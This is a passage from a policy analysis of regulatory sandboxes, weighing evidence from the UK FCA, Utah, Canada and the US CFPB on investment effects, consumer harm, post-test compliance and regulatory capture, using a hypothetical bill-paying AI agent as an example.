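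If the sandbox also benefited other firms, the company-level comparison would understate its effect on its own firms, because the matched start-ups came from the same industries and would have gained too. If the matched start-ups instead lost customers to sandbox firms, as Knight and Mitchell fear, the comparison would overstate the effect.

### Evidence from other countries

Evidence from outside the UK is more limited. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry* (Goo and Heo, 2020) compared nine countries that had introduced sandboxes, including the UK, Singapore and Australia, with nine that had not, including the United States, Germany and China. After countries introduced a sandbox, total venture investment in fintech grew by 37.7% on average, and the average size of an investment grew by 86.4%. Both increases were larger than in the countries without sandboxes, and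 they remained significant after controlling for financial development and capacity for innovation.

The number of deals did not increase, and the test statistic points to a fairly clear fall, although the study reports only that its prediction of a rise failed. Investors were therefore making fewer, larger investments, which is not what one would expect if sandboxes were opening the market to start-ups that had previously struggled to raise money. With nine countries in each group, a few very large deals could also strongly influence the averages. The study counts all fintech investment in a country, so it cannot show whether sandbox firms received any of it.

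South Korea's figures have no comparison group. The FSC, the country's financial regulator, counted about 120 billion won of investment in 11 fintech firms among the sandbox's effects. Later, Asia Business Daily's *88 Innovation Finance Cases in Testing Phase... 273.2 Billion KRW Investment Results* put the investment linked to sandbox projects at about 273 billion won. Some of these firms would have raised money anyway, and the totals don't show how many.

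### How officials use the figures

The FCA's ten-year review includes the funding gain in its headline statistics, citing an independent study that found sandbox firms 50% more likely to raise funding than their peers and that they raise 15% more on average. The researchers were estimating the change in funding after firms entered the sandbox, and they found that the gain faded. The FCA's wording could easily be read as a comparison between sandbox firms and other firms, and selection alone could explain a difference of that kind. The FCA's page of statistics mentions neither the fading nor the results of Hellmann and colleagues.

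The City of London Corporation, which governs and promotes London's financial district, repeats both numbers in The Global City's *Ten years of the sandbox model* (2026) and adds that they "are not marginal gains". The article then promotes the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox for AI, but that is a technical environment, whereas the firms in the study were entering tests with real customers.

A much larger figure appears in the UK government's plans for AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has proposed an economy-wide sandbox in which firms could deploy AI products under temporary exemptions from regulation. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) predicts that participants will receive "6.6 times more investment than without sandboxing", and cites the OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* (2023). In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*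 (2025), the minister Baroness Lloyd cited Goo and Heo for the claim that firms in an earlier FCA sandbox had received 6.6 times more investment than non-participants.

In their review of earlier work, not as a finding of their own, Goo and Heo mention that 30% of the firms that completed the first UK cohort attracted investment, and that average investment rose 6.6 times afterwards. If they mean the 18 firms that tested in cohort 1, 30% is five or six firms. This compares the same firms before and after the sandbox, and start-ups that survive usually raise larger sums as they grow. There is no comparison with firms that didn't take part, and no estimate of what would have happened without the sandbox.

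Lloyd added that the exact amount of investment was uncertain. ITPro's *The tech industry reacts to the UK's AI Growth Lab* was less careful, reporting that firms in the new scheme could attract 6.6 times the funding they would otherwise get. The best estimate from the published research is 15% more capital, or 1.15 times what firms would otherwise raise.

Even a sound estimate of how the FCA's sandbox affected fundraising might not apply to DSIT's. The FCA cannot waive legislation, whereas DSIT wants ministers to be able to suspend specified regulations for firms in a pilot. Investors might value such an exemption more than a restricted licence, or they might worry about what would happen to the business when it ended.

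### What funding cannot show about safety

Cornelli and colleagues are more cautious than the officials who quote them, and write that their results do not imply that sandboxes are "unambiguously welfare-enhancing". Running a sandbox costs money, and the scheme was too new for them to assess its effect on consumers or financial stability. Data on whether firms raised capital were already available, so they measured that.

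Investors' decisions are a poor substitute for the missing evidence, partly because most investors who responded to admission must have done so before the FCA had a final report to review. The funding gain was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, which is about as long as a test normally lasts. If one start-up's bill-paying agent gets one payment in a thousand wrong and another's gets one in ten thousand wrong, both firms get the same benefit from admission when nobody has measured the difference yet.

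Investors also have limited reason to care about the difference once they know it. They lose money if the firm has to compensate its customers or its reputation suffers, but not directly when a customer fails to notice a mistaken payment or the customer's bank bears the loss. A firm can therefore be a good investment even if its product loses other people money.

Extra capital may increase the total harm, because it lets a firm reach more customers before anyone finds the faults in its product. If 15% more capital let the less accurate agent serve 1.15 million households instead of a million, its errors would rise from 10,000 to 11,500 a month.

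## Were consumers harmed or protected during tests?

The FCA does not appear to have published how many customers complained, lost money or received compensation during its sandbox tests. In 2017 the FCA reported that every test had kept to its standard safeguards, and that one firm had used its exit plan because too few customers signed up. Neither fact shows whether customers were harmed, because a firm can follow every agreed safeguard and still lose a customer's money, and a test can close for lack of demand whether or not it was safe.

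The FCA's ten-year review and its freedom-of-information reply of May 2026 both give figures for applications and acceptances. The regulator receives a final report on every test, so it could probably also count complaints and losses. Other financial regulators may have done so. Outside finance, detailed figures exist for Utah's legal services sandbox, where firms must report their clients' complaints. The argument that consumers were safe in the FCA's tests relies mostly on how the safeguards were designed.

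### How the safeguards limit losses

The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* start from the principle that retail consumers should not bear the risks of a test. Retail consumers should always keep access to the ombudsman and the compensation scheme. Only sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims, where the law allows it. These rights help after a loss, so the FCA adds other safeguards to prevent losses or make sure the firm can pay for them.

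The most general safeguard is a strict limit on the size of the test. Suppose a bill-paying agent gets one payment in a thousand wrong and serves 500 households, each with ten bills a month, for six months. It makes 30,000 payments and about 30 mistakes. Capping the number of customers reduces the total harm but not the harm to each customer affected. If one mistake is paying a forged invoice from a household's savings, that household loses as much as it would have without a cap. The test plan can also limit transactions, and a maximum payment size would protect the household better.

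Refund guarantees move the loss from the customer to the firm. Several early sandbox firms sent money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and then into the destination's currency. The digital currency could change in value on the way, and transfer times were uncertain. In many of these tests, the FCA made the firm guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. One firm tested transfers from pounds to South African rand. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the firm offered a better rate than all the established competitors it checked. The FCA did not publish the number of transfers or say whether anyone needed a refund.

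A guarantee protects customers only if the firm can pay, so the FCA sometimes requires extra capital. One firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its market value, interest-free. On a £300,000 house the loan would be £285,000, so ten unsold houses in a falling market would require £2.85 million. The FCA made the firm hold more capital than normally required to cover such promises. Demand for the service was higher than expected, and each new customer adds to the amount the firm may have to lend, so a capital requirement works best together with a cap on customer numbers.

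The FCA also reviews firms' technology before a test and has required some firms to undergo penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system so that the firm can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. This guards against losses that hit every customer at once, and it would be valuable for the bill-paying agent, which has access to people's bank accounts. But an agent can also lose money without a break-in, by paying a convincing fake bill emailed to the customer, and a test of the firm's servers might not reveal that weakness.

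### Tests of automated advice

The closest precedent for testing an AI agent is the testing of automated financial advice, in which an algorithm recommends what customers should do with their money. The main risk is unsuitable advice, and in most of these tests the FCA had qualified advisers check the algorithm's output. In one test, apparently of debt advice, an experienced adviser was present when the customer used the service. The adviser could change a recommendation before the customer received it, and the firm could then correct the algorithm.

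The FCA concluded that testing had given firms a chance to make sure their products were suitable for the wider market. It did not publish how often the advisers changed the advice, which would have been the most useful result. If it had reported, for example, that advisers corrected 40 of 1,000 recommendations, a supervisor could have estimated how many customers would have received bad advice without them, and asked how serious the errors were. Recommendations made after each correction to the algorithm would have needed a separate count, because the correction changed the product.

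Without such figures, an absence of harm in these tests is weak evidence about the algorithms. The customers received advice from an algorithm and a human adviser together, while the firm may eventually want to sell the algorithm's advice alone. The better the adviser is at catching mistakes, the less the customers' experience reveals about how many the algorithm makes.

Advice also gives the adviser time to step in between the recommendation and the customer's decision to act on it. The bill-paying agent leaves no such gap. A firm could create one by having the agent prepare each payment and a person release it. With 500 households, that person would have to check about 5,000 bills a month, as well as the transfers between accounts. Someone who has approved several hundred correct payments may stop reading them closely. The check would also slow the agent down, so the firm would learn little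 from the test about how the agent performs when it acts alone.

Another test in the FCA's 2017 report resembles the agent's other task, moving spare money into savings. With its customers' permission, a large firm shared their current-account data with a technology company, which identified amounts they could afford to save. The customers saved significantly more than a control group of similar people. This is better evidence than most in the report because the control group shows roughly what would have happened without the product. But the FCA did not report the size of the difference, the number of customers, or whether anyone went overdrawn after saving too much, a harm that a firm could miss if it measured only the intended benefit.

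### What Utah counted

Utah's Supreme Court opened its sandbox for legal services in 2020. The sandbox waives professional rules so that non-lawyers can own legal businesses, and non-lawyers or software can provide some legal help. The Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office* describes it as a test of whether access to justice can improve without more harm to consumers. The court has authorised it until August 2027.

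Measuring harm was part of the design. According to Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, firms must report to the regulator every month or every three months, depending on how far they depart from ordinary legal practice. For each service they record what the client wanted and received, the price, the legal outcome and any complaint. The regulator counts three kinds of harm:

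- The client gets an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result.
- The client fails to exercise a legal right through ignorance or bad advice.
- The client buys an unnecessary or inappropriate service.

Cornett and colleagues found that by January 2024, firms had delivered 76,216 services and the regulator had received 14 complaints, nine of them about one of these harms. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) includes an earlier count from Stanford researchers, and LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) includes a later count.

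| Count up to | Services | All complaints | Harm-related complaints | Services per harm-related complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | About 23,350 | 11 | 6 | 3,892 |
| January 2024 | 76,216 | 14 | 9 | 8,468 |
| April 2025 | Not given | 20 | Not given | 5,869 |

The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update* (2022) reports that early complaints, through September 2022, included two from clients about a wrong or inappropriate legal result and three about failing to exercise their rights. With so few complaints, the rates are unstable. One more harm-related complaint by January 2024 would have changed the rate from one in 8,468 to one in 7,622.

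Cornett and colleagues repeat the regulator's figure of one complaint of any kind per 4,011 services, but 14 complaints in 76,216 services is one per 5,444. The complaint rate per client is also higher than the rate per service, because one client can receive several services. Jeffrey Eisenberg, a trial lawyer who represents consumers, noted that by August 2022 firms had provided more than 27,000 services to just over 20,000 clients.

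Utah's figures are also little evidence about software that works alone. Lawyers, their employees or form-filling software supervised by lawyers delivered about four fifths of the services. A legal AI agent would belong in the regulator's "high innovation" category, which was for non-lawyers and software with little or no continuing involvement from a lawyer. The regulator had authorised one firm in that category, and it withdrew before serving anyone, so the low complaint rate comes entirely from services in which lawyers played a larger part.

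### Harm that complaints miss

Clients can complain only about problems they notice. Two of Utah's three harms are hard for victims to notice, because someone who loses a right through ignorance may never learn of the loss, and someone who buys an unnecessary service may believe it was needed. The bill-paying agent's customers would also find small overpayments hard to notice.

Clients who do notice have limited reason to tell the regulator. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* warns that the office does not help individuals resolve their complaints, so a client who wants a refund would do better to go to the firm or a court. Firms are supposed to pass on the complaints they receive, but the complaint count then depends partly on reporting by the businesses it is meant to monitor.

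Since March 2023, Utah has also required firms to survey their clients. Firms must ask how likely the client is to recommend the service and include an open question, such as how the client benefited from it. The example question is worded as if the client benefited, and a satisfied client may still have received bad advice.

Audits can find harm that clients overlook. In Utah, two independent lawyers review a firm's case files and judge the quality of the work. Three audits up to January 2024 found no material or substantial harm and at least satisfactory service. But the firm gathers the 20 files for an audit, so it could leave out the worst cases. If each audit covered 20 files, the auditors saw 60 cases from a scheme that had delivered more than 76,000 services. Choosing the files at random from the firm's full records would cost little and make the audits far more informative.

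Cornett and colleagues acknowledge that data on the quality of services is "extremely limited" and that nobody systematically tracks equivalent data for traditional lawyers. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether one harm-related complaint per 8,468 services is better or worse than normal. The evaluators also have ties to the scheme. Their report came from IAALS, a research institute whose model Utah adapted. Lucy Ricca, one of the Stanford researchers interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025), was the Utah office's first executive director.

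Neighbouring Arizona's experience suggests that official counts can miss a lot. Arizona lets non-lawyers own law firms under a permanent licensing scheme, not a sandbox. The Stanford researchers relied on published disciplinary orders there and found remarkably little evidence of harm. Reporters from *The Arizona Republic* interviewed clients and read court records. As LawNext reports, they found that clients, prosecutors and others had accused more than a dozen licensed firms of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws. The court had disciplined only two firms, both mildly.

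The accusations include illegal automated calls and a scheme to exploit car accident victims in Alabama. At least half of the licensed firms do business outside Arizona, so many unhappy clients may have complained to authorities in their own states. The accusations don't prove harm, and Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, replied that she had yet to see data showing more harm at these firms than at ordinary ones. That is a fair objection to the claim that the reform made clients worse off, but disciplinary orders are still an unreliable measure of harm, because the reporters found serious allegations that had not led to any orders.

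### Harm after the test

Some harm takes longer to appear than any test lasts. Wills and other end-of-life planning were the largest category of service in Utah's sandbox for most of its first 18 months of data. Heirs may discover a mistake in a will only when they try to use it after the client dies. Harm from unsuitable pension advice is also slow to appear. Six months without complaints is reassuring about a money transfer, because customers soon know whether the money arrived, but much less so about a product whose faults take decades to emerge.

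The safeguards can also end with the test. Once the FCA lifts the restrictions on a firm's licence, the firm can take on more customers, and it may no longer have an adviser checking every recommendation. The ordinary rules then apply, but the product is used in conditions that the test did not include. About a fifth of the firms in the FCA's sandbox later shut down, but that figure does not measure whether their customers lost anything.

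The reporting rule in Utah's separate law for a general business sandbox would fill part of the reporting gap in finance. The law requires each firm to submit a report within 30 days of leaving the sandbox, listing any consumer harm, lawsuits and complaints made to the relevant agencies. The state can remove a firm immediately if there is evidence of significant harm. A financial regulator could require the same list in its final reports and publish the totals without naming firms. It would need a second report a year or more later to capture harms that take longer to appear.

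### Do customers know what protection they have?

Consumer lawyers have a more basic concern that customers may not know which rules apply to them. Poncibò and Zoboli's *Sandboxes and Consumer Protection* cites a study for the European Commission, which warned that people may assume consumer law applies in full when the firm is exempt from part of it. The paper also cites a 2019 survey by the World Bank and CGAP, a group that promotes financial services for poor people, in which 52% of regulators granted temporary waivers from full consumer protection rules. Of the 23 regulators that dealt with sandboxes, almost 70% had put consumer safeguards in place.

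A customer who misunderstands the rules may take a risk they would otherwise refuse, or fail to keep the records they need for a claim. The European financial supervisors therefore recommend that firms tell customers that they are taking part in a test, what this means for them, how the firm will treat them when the test ends and how they can get compensation. Denmark also requires firms to state that the regulator has not endorsed the product. The FCA treats disclosure to retail customers as an additional safeguard that may be necessary in some tests.

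Poncibò and Zoboli welcome sandbox testing as a way to prevent harm before a product reaches the mass market, and they rate the FCA's consumer protections highly compared with those of other schemes. Their concern applies more strongly where a regulator waives consumer rules than to an FCA test that uses only a restricted licence. Disclosure can also backfire, because some customers may find the regulator's involvement reassuring despite a disclaimer.

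Supporters of sandboxes can reply that a small supervised test exposes fewer people than an unsupervised launch. The FCA argued similarly that small tests of digital-currency transfers let firms understand the risks and improve their controls before a full launch. The strength of this argument depends on what the firm would otherwise have done. If it would have obtained a full licence and sold the product to everyone, the test exposes a few hundred people to the early faults instead of many thousands. If it would never have launched, the test exposes people to a risk they would not have faced, though they may also gain from the product. The argument is strongest for a product that needs no licence, because the firm could launch it unsupervised, but such a firm also has the least reason to apply to a sandbox.

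The argument also assumes that firms correct what goes wrong before they expand. This has some support, because about a third of the firms that tested in cohort 1 significantly changed their business model before a wider launch. But the FCA did not say how many of those changes made the product safer and how many made it easier to sell.

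## Did firms comply after testing?

Once a test ends, customers depend on the firm to follow the rules without a case officer watching. The FCA came closest to reporting on this in 2017, when it said that most firms with a restricted licence had gained full authorisation after their tests. It gave no number and left out firms that tested without such a licence. More importantly, the FCA grants full authorisation before a firm does business at full scale, so authorisation cannot show how the firm behaves afterwards.

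### What a full licence shows

To be authorised, a firm must meet the conditions for the business it wants to do, which include being competent and financially viable. The FCA found sandbox firms harder to assess than conventional ones, and sometimes asked them for information it would not normally need. To move from a restricted licence to a full one, a firm must pass a second, more demanding check. A firm whose test had gone badly would probably struggle to pass it.

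A full licence doesn't show that a firm kept complying after testing. Suppose the start-up with the bill-paying agent gains its full licence in March, after showing the FCA a sound procedure for handling complaints. By September it has ten times as many customers and leaves their complaints unanswered for months. It is now breaking the rules, but it still has its licence, so a count of authorised firms would include it among the successes. A firm can also pay a fine and stay authorised. A firm without a full licence has not necessarily broken any rules, because it may have sold its product to a bank or moved into work that needs no licence.

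The FCA also reports, in *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), that firms using its innovation services gained authorisation about 40% faster than the standard time. This benefits firms, and it probably happened because a case officer had already helped them prepare. But the figure measures how quickly the FCA reached its decision, not how firms behaved afterwards.

### The missing follow-up

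In the same 2019 report, the FCA said that about 80% of the firms that had successfully tested were still operating. It promised to collect more information from the firms it supported and formally monitor their progress, to compare them with similar unsupported firms. The FCA does not appear to have published such a comparison for compliance, or the number of sandbox firms it later fined, restricted or ordered to compensate customers.

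The FCA has mostly published information about firms' growth after testing. Its ten-year review gives updates on selected firms. Otonomos, which puts private companies' share records on a blockchain, "continues to grow its business". Globacap, a platform for raising capital, launched after its test and appeared in Deloitte's list of the UK's fastest-growing technology firms. In *Innovation Insights*, the FCA reports that Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial disclosures clearer, raised about £2.7 million. These firms may have excellent compliance records, but growth and fundraising are not evidence of that.

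Firms sometimes examine compliance during a test. Count Finance, whose app gives fully automated financial advice, used the sandbox to test whether its advice was accurate, reliable and compliant. To find out whether such a firm stays compliant, the FCA would have to check again after the algorithm had changed and the firm had expanded beyond the small group of customers recruited for the test.

An outsider could do part of this work. The FCA publishes the names of firms that have tested in its sandbox and directs readers to its public register for their current status. A researcher could match those names with enforcement notices and ombudsman decisions, then do the same for similar firms that never entered the sandbox.

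However, if the FCA took formal action against 1% of small financial firms each year, 100 sandbox firms would have only about five cases over five years, too few to distinguish a real difference from chance. Enforcement notices can also miss misconduct, as Arizona's disciplinary orders can, so complaints and routine inspections would be more informative.

### Canada's crypto platforms

Canada has a fuller record of what happens after a sandbox. It covers online platforms where people trade and store cryptoassets. Their clients often hold a contractual right to the assets instead of the assets themselves, and Canadian regulators treat that right as a possible security or derivative. This brought the platforms under securities law, which fit their business poorly, so they needed waivers, which Canadian law calls exemptive relief.

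The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), the umbrella body for the country's provincial and territorial regulators, granted the early waivers through its sandbox. The first went to Wealthsimple, according to Stikeman Elliott's *Wealthsimple Digital Assets Inc. becomes Canada’s first registered crypto asset platform*. The waiver was temporary and allowed the firm to offer only Bitcoin and Ether.

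In *Sandbox Fictions*, Douglas Sarro, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, examines what followed and concludes that regulators reduced the most serious risk to clients, which is that a platform's managers will steal their assets or fail to keep them safe. Clients had good reason to fear this, because customers' assets were missing when the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX collapsed in 2019 and when the much larger FTX collapsed in 2022. Clients can also do little about poor custody, because they may discover it only when they try to withdraw their money.

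Regulators handled other risks less well. A sandbox is supposed to let a regulator see problems early, but Sarro found that Canadian regulators tended to act either when a risk resembled a familiar one in the traditional securities business or after clients had suffered enough harm to draw public attention to the regulators' apparent inaction. Custody was a familiar risk, since stockbrokers also hold their clients' assets.

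A change in 2023 looks like an example of the second. Platforms still waiting for registration had to accept stricter conditions or stop operating in Canada. The law firm Dentons says the conditions were meant to protect investors from the solvency and other problems that several major platforms had suffered in 2022. Canadian regulators could have foreseen at least some of those problems, because QuadrigaCX had collapsed in Canada in 2019.

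### Waivers that outlast the test

In the FCA's design, a firm that leaves the sandbox either stops or meets the ordinary rules. Canada's platforms did neither. When Sarro wrote, 19 of them were operating under individual waivers, long after they had nominally left the sandbox. The terms sometimes differed between platforms, and regulators did not publicly explain why.

Firms outside crypto were also in this position. The CSA lists an October 2016 decision for AngelList, a website that connects start-ups with investors, and amended decisions in 2018, 2019 and 2023. An amendment may simply keep a waiver up to date, but after more than six years the arrangement is hard to call a test.

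The CSA has tried to move crypto platforms into a more general system. In August 2024 it ordered them to register with the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), a self-regulatory body for investment firms, according to Exner's *Evolving crypto regulatory landscape* (2025). In February 2026 CIRO published a common framework for keeping clients' digital assets safe, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *CIRO’s Digital Asset Custody Framework* (2026).

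Regulators still issued decisions for individual firms, including one in July 2026 for a platform called Satstreet. Satstreet had given regulators an undertaking in March 2023 while it waited to register, but that undertaking expired in April 2025, more than a year before the decision. The terms in *Satstreet Inc* (2026), published by Saskatchewan's financial regulator, the FCAA, apply to Satstreet's circumstances and set no precedent for other firms. Satstreet must also apply to join CIRO, so even this decision is meant to be temporary.

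A regulator can write a waiver for one firm much faster than it can write rules for an industry, and can change the terms as it learns. Because the conditions are binding, a waiver is also safer for clients than leaving the platform unregulated. But 19 sets of terms are hard for clients to compare and for staff to enforce. A platform might also offer clients weaker protections than its rival does only because it negotiated at a different time.

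Long-lived waivers also make it hard to tell whether a firm has complied. The CSA stated publicly that trading in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, was contrary to the terms of the waivers. Yet Sarro found that regulators tolerated it on the platforms during 2023 and 2024. A platform that offered stablecoins was apparently breaching its written conditions, but would look compliant if judged by enforcement actions.

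Sarro suggests that sandbox designers should decide in advance how to monitor products after they leave the sandbox and when general rules must replace individual waivers. Sarro also argues that regulators should use a sandbox to test new ways of achieving their existing aims, including consumer protection, rather than give it the separate goal of promoting innovation.

### What Ontario's inspectors found

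Canada's Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) has checked whether platforms kept to the conditions of their waivers. In a December 2024 notice, it reported on six platforms based in Ontario (OSC, 2024). Four had a waiver from the usual duty to check that each trade suits the client. In exchange, they had to judge whether the client should have an account at all, and to set a limit on the client's losses. All six had to cap how much most clients could buy.

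| Condition | Platforms it applied to | What the OSC found |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a client's yearly purchases under a fixed cap | 6 | No breaches |
| Judge whether an account is appropriate for the client | 4 | Box-ticking and outdated information |
| Set a loss limit that fits the client | 4 | Numerous limits that did not |
| Act when a client reaches the loss limit | 4 | Some clients traded on with no meaningful response |

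The cap limited an ordinary client's purchases, minus sales, to C$30,000 in any 12 months. Some wealthier or more experienced clients of the other two platforms could buy up to C$100,000 or without limit. The cap did not cover Bitcoin, Ether, Bitcoin Cash, Litecoin or approved stablecoins, and it did not apply to clients in four provinces, including British Columbia and Quebec. A client in Ontario could therefore lose far more than C$30,000 on Bitcoin without the platform breaching the cap.

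For the account check, a platform had to consider the client's finances, risk tolerance and knowledge of crypto, as well as the assets on offer. The OSC found cases of a "mechanical" approach, in which the platform collected answers but did not follow up on inconsistent ones. Some platforms also did not keep client information up to date. As a result, platforms sometimes opened or maintained accounts for people who should not have had them.

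The loss limits were supposed to reflect what each client could afford to lose. Some platforms considered only the client's appetite for risk. Others tied the limit to market movements, such as a 20% fall in the price of Bitcoin over 60 days. Such a limit would trigger a warning for every client on the same day, whether the client had C$500 or their life savings at stake. The OSC recommended a dollar amount instead, which a platform could set as a share of the client's net financial assets. At 5%, a client with C$40,000 would have a limit of C$2,000.

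When a client traded past the limit, the OSC expected the platform to give stronger warnings as losses mounted, possibly impose a temporary restriction, and reassess whether the account was still appropriate. It did not expect the platform to block the client automatically, and trading past the limit was not in itself a breach. In the cases the OSC criticised, the platform had not monitored the limit effectively or had done nothing meaningful once the client passed it.

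These failures matter more because, under the waiver, the four platforms no longer had to check each trade, and the account check and loss limit were meant to make up for that. A client whose platform handled both badly lost the ordinary protection and got little in its place.

### How much six platforms can show

The platforms kept to the C$30,000 limit on a client's purchases, but some did badly on conditions that required judgement. This may be because software can add up purchases and refuse any order that would exceed the limit, while deciding what a client can afford to lose means asking about income and savings, questioning odd answers, and sometimes discouraging a client whose trades earn the platform money.

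Six firms are too few to establish a general rule. Even if 39% of such platforms breached the cap, a random sample of six would include none of them about one time in twenty, and the OSC did not say it chose the six at random. There is even less evidence on judgement, because the account check and loss limit applied to only four platforms. The OSC did not say how many of the four failed on each point, though it attributed some faults to more than one firm.

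The difference between the two kinds of condition is not clear-cut either. Platforms had to review each client's account at least once a year, which is easy to count, yet some used outdated information. The good result on the cap may be partly due to its exemptions, since many clients who bought mainly Bitcoin and Ether would never have come near it. Vague wording can also cause breaches. A platform that set every limit at a 20% loss may have believed it was complying until the OSC explained what "appropriate" meant.

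The pattern is still a useful warning for anyone writing conditions for an AI agent. The seller of the bill-paying agent could enforce a maximum payment of £300 in software, and a supervisor could check it from the payment records. If the agent also had to consult the customer about any suspicious bill, the firm and the supervisor could disagree about which bills were suspicious. The second condition might prevent more serious losses, but compliance with the first would not be evidence of compliance with the second.

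The OSC named no platforms in the notice and announced no penalties. It described better practice, encouraged platforms to assess themselves, and said it would take appropriate action where it found breaches.

### Payactiv and the appearance of endorsement

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ended special treatment for two companies in June 2022. One of them, Payactiv, lets employees draw wages they have already earned before payday and recovers the money from their next pay. If this counted as credit, Payactiv would have to follow the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose what a loan costs.

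In November 2020 the CFPB published a general opinion that such schemes were not credit if they met certain conditions, such as charging the employee nothing. It added that schemes with small fees might qualify too and invited their providers to apply for individual approval. The CFPB approved Payactiv through its Compliance Assistance Sandbox the next month. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022) reports that 96 organisations and individuals later urged the CFPB to treat the products as credit and criticised Payactiv's approval in particular.

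On 3 June 2022 the CFPB told Payactiv that it was considering ending the approval because the company had made public statements wrongly suggesting that the bureau endorsed its products. Payactiv had essentially tried to use the certification effect for its own benefit. On 21 June it told the CFPB that it planned to change its fees. The approval covered only the existing product, so the new fees would have required an amended order. Payactiv asked the CFPB to end the approval instead, which let it change the fees quickly and without review.

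Payactiv had held its approval for about 18 months when the CFPB issued its warning. The approval then ended at Payactiv's request, not as a penalty. The CFPB did not announce that Payactiv had harmed employees or broken lending law. The case shows that a company may advertise a limited legal decision as official approval, and that a regulator has to watch for this after it grants the relief.

### Upstart and its changing AI model

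Upstart's case is closer to the problem of supervising an AI agent. The company supplies banks with an AI model that uses unconventional data to decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate. Such a model can discriminate without anyone intending it, for example by relying on information that correlates with race. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids such discrimination.

Upstart received the CFPB's first no-action letter in September 2017. The CFPB (2017) set a three-year term and kept the right to supervise the company. According to the CFPB's *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation*, Upstart had to report regularly on its lending and compliance. Upstart received a second three-year letter in November 2020. While it lasted, the CFPB would not take action against Upstart for discrimination in its underwriting and pricing. In return, Upstart had to notify the bureau before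 making significant changes to its model.

Banks used Upstart's platform to make 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, according to the CFPB. With a test that large, Upstart's letter offered little of the protection that a cap on customer numbers gives.

On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add many more variables to the model. The bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart then applied to have its letter expire early, on 30 May. The bureau treated this as a request to end the letter, and ended it on 8 June.

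Upstart gave up the letter mainly because of the review. Banking Dive reports that the CFPB stated in its order that Upstart wanted to make urgent changes that would not be possible if the bureau reviewed them properly. Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022) quotes Upstart's own application, in which the company argued that it needed to change the model promptly as credit markets moved and that further urgent revisions were likely.

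Upstart probably had other reasons too. It also mentioned changing priorities at the bureau, according to Manas's *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request* (2022). The CFPB had issued the second letter under Kathy Kraninger, a director appointed by President Trump, as American Banker's *CFPB ends no-action letter with fintech lender Upstart Network* notes. Under her successor, Rohit Chopra, the CFPB had announced in May 2022 that its no-action letters and sandbox were ineffective, though it kept accepting applications for both. Upstart may have expected the letter to be worth less and the reviews to be stricter than when it applied.

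The CFPB did want to monitor Upstart more strictly. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) quotes the bureau's explanation that people might mistake the letter for an endorsement, so it would need "more rigorous monitoring and assessment" to keep the letter in force. The bureau conceded that this would stop Upstart from making quick decisions about its model. Rechecking an AI system after each change takes time, and Upstart was unwilling to wait.

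### Did the model lend fairly?

According to figures that Upstart supplied and the CFPB published in 2019, Upstart's lending model approved 27% more applicants than a conventional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. These figures describe the model more than two years before Upstart proposed the new variables, so they don't show how the revised version would lend.

A model that approves more applicants is not necessarily fair. Suppose a conventional model approves 400 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another, while a new model approves 560 and 329. Total approvals rise by 27% and both groups are better off, but the gap between their approval rates grows from 10 percentage points to 23. Whether the new model is discriminating depends on the reasons for the gap, such as differences in how likely the applicants are to repay.

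In its order, the CFPB said it "has not performed the analysis necessary to conclude" whether Upstart's model broke the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. By then Upstart had held a no-action letter for most of the previous five years and had been required to send the bureau data on its lending. Neither how long the letter lasted nor the fact that it ended is therefore evidence of whether the model discriminated.

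Both American companies lost some legal protection by giving up their special treatment, but they could keep selling because they did not need the CFPB's approval to stay in business. A start-up with a restricted licence from the FCA does not have that option, because it cannot legally do regulated business without permission. An AI developer with a no-action letter can give it up if reviews are too slow, whereas the FCA can make a licensed firm wait.

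## Do regulators learn from sandboxes or get captured by them?

The FCA can make a licensed firm wait, but this protects customers only if it is willing to do so. A sandbox might weaken that willingness, because staff spend months helping firms that their own organisation has chosen. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it regulates instead of the public. Allen observes that capture can be openly corrupt or much more subtle, and the case against sandboxes concerns the subtle kind. Subtle capture is hard to detect because regulators are also supposed to learn about a new technology through the close contact that might lead to capture.

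### How capture could happen

A regulator running a sandbox gets much of its information about a product from the firm selling it. The firm proposes the measures of success, collects the results and writes the final report. Allen argues that a regulator that hears mainly from industry, and seldom from independent researchers or consumer groups, may adopt industry's views, which is known as cognitive capture. Suppose the bill-paying agent renews a gym membership that the customer had meant to cancel. The firm might record a successful payment, while the customer would call it a mistake. A case officer who sees only the firm's figures will accept the firm's definition of an error as well as its error rate.

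Technical complexity makes those figures harder to challenge. Allen points out that regulators without technical expertise cannot properly evaluate what firms tell them, and she expects this to be as serious a problem with AI as with fintech. If the agent pays a forged invoice and the firm calls it a rare quirk of the underlying model, a case officer needs someone who can check whether it would happen again. Otherwise the regulator has to take the firm's word or delay the test without being able to explain why.

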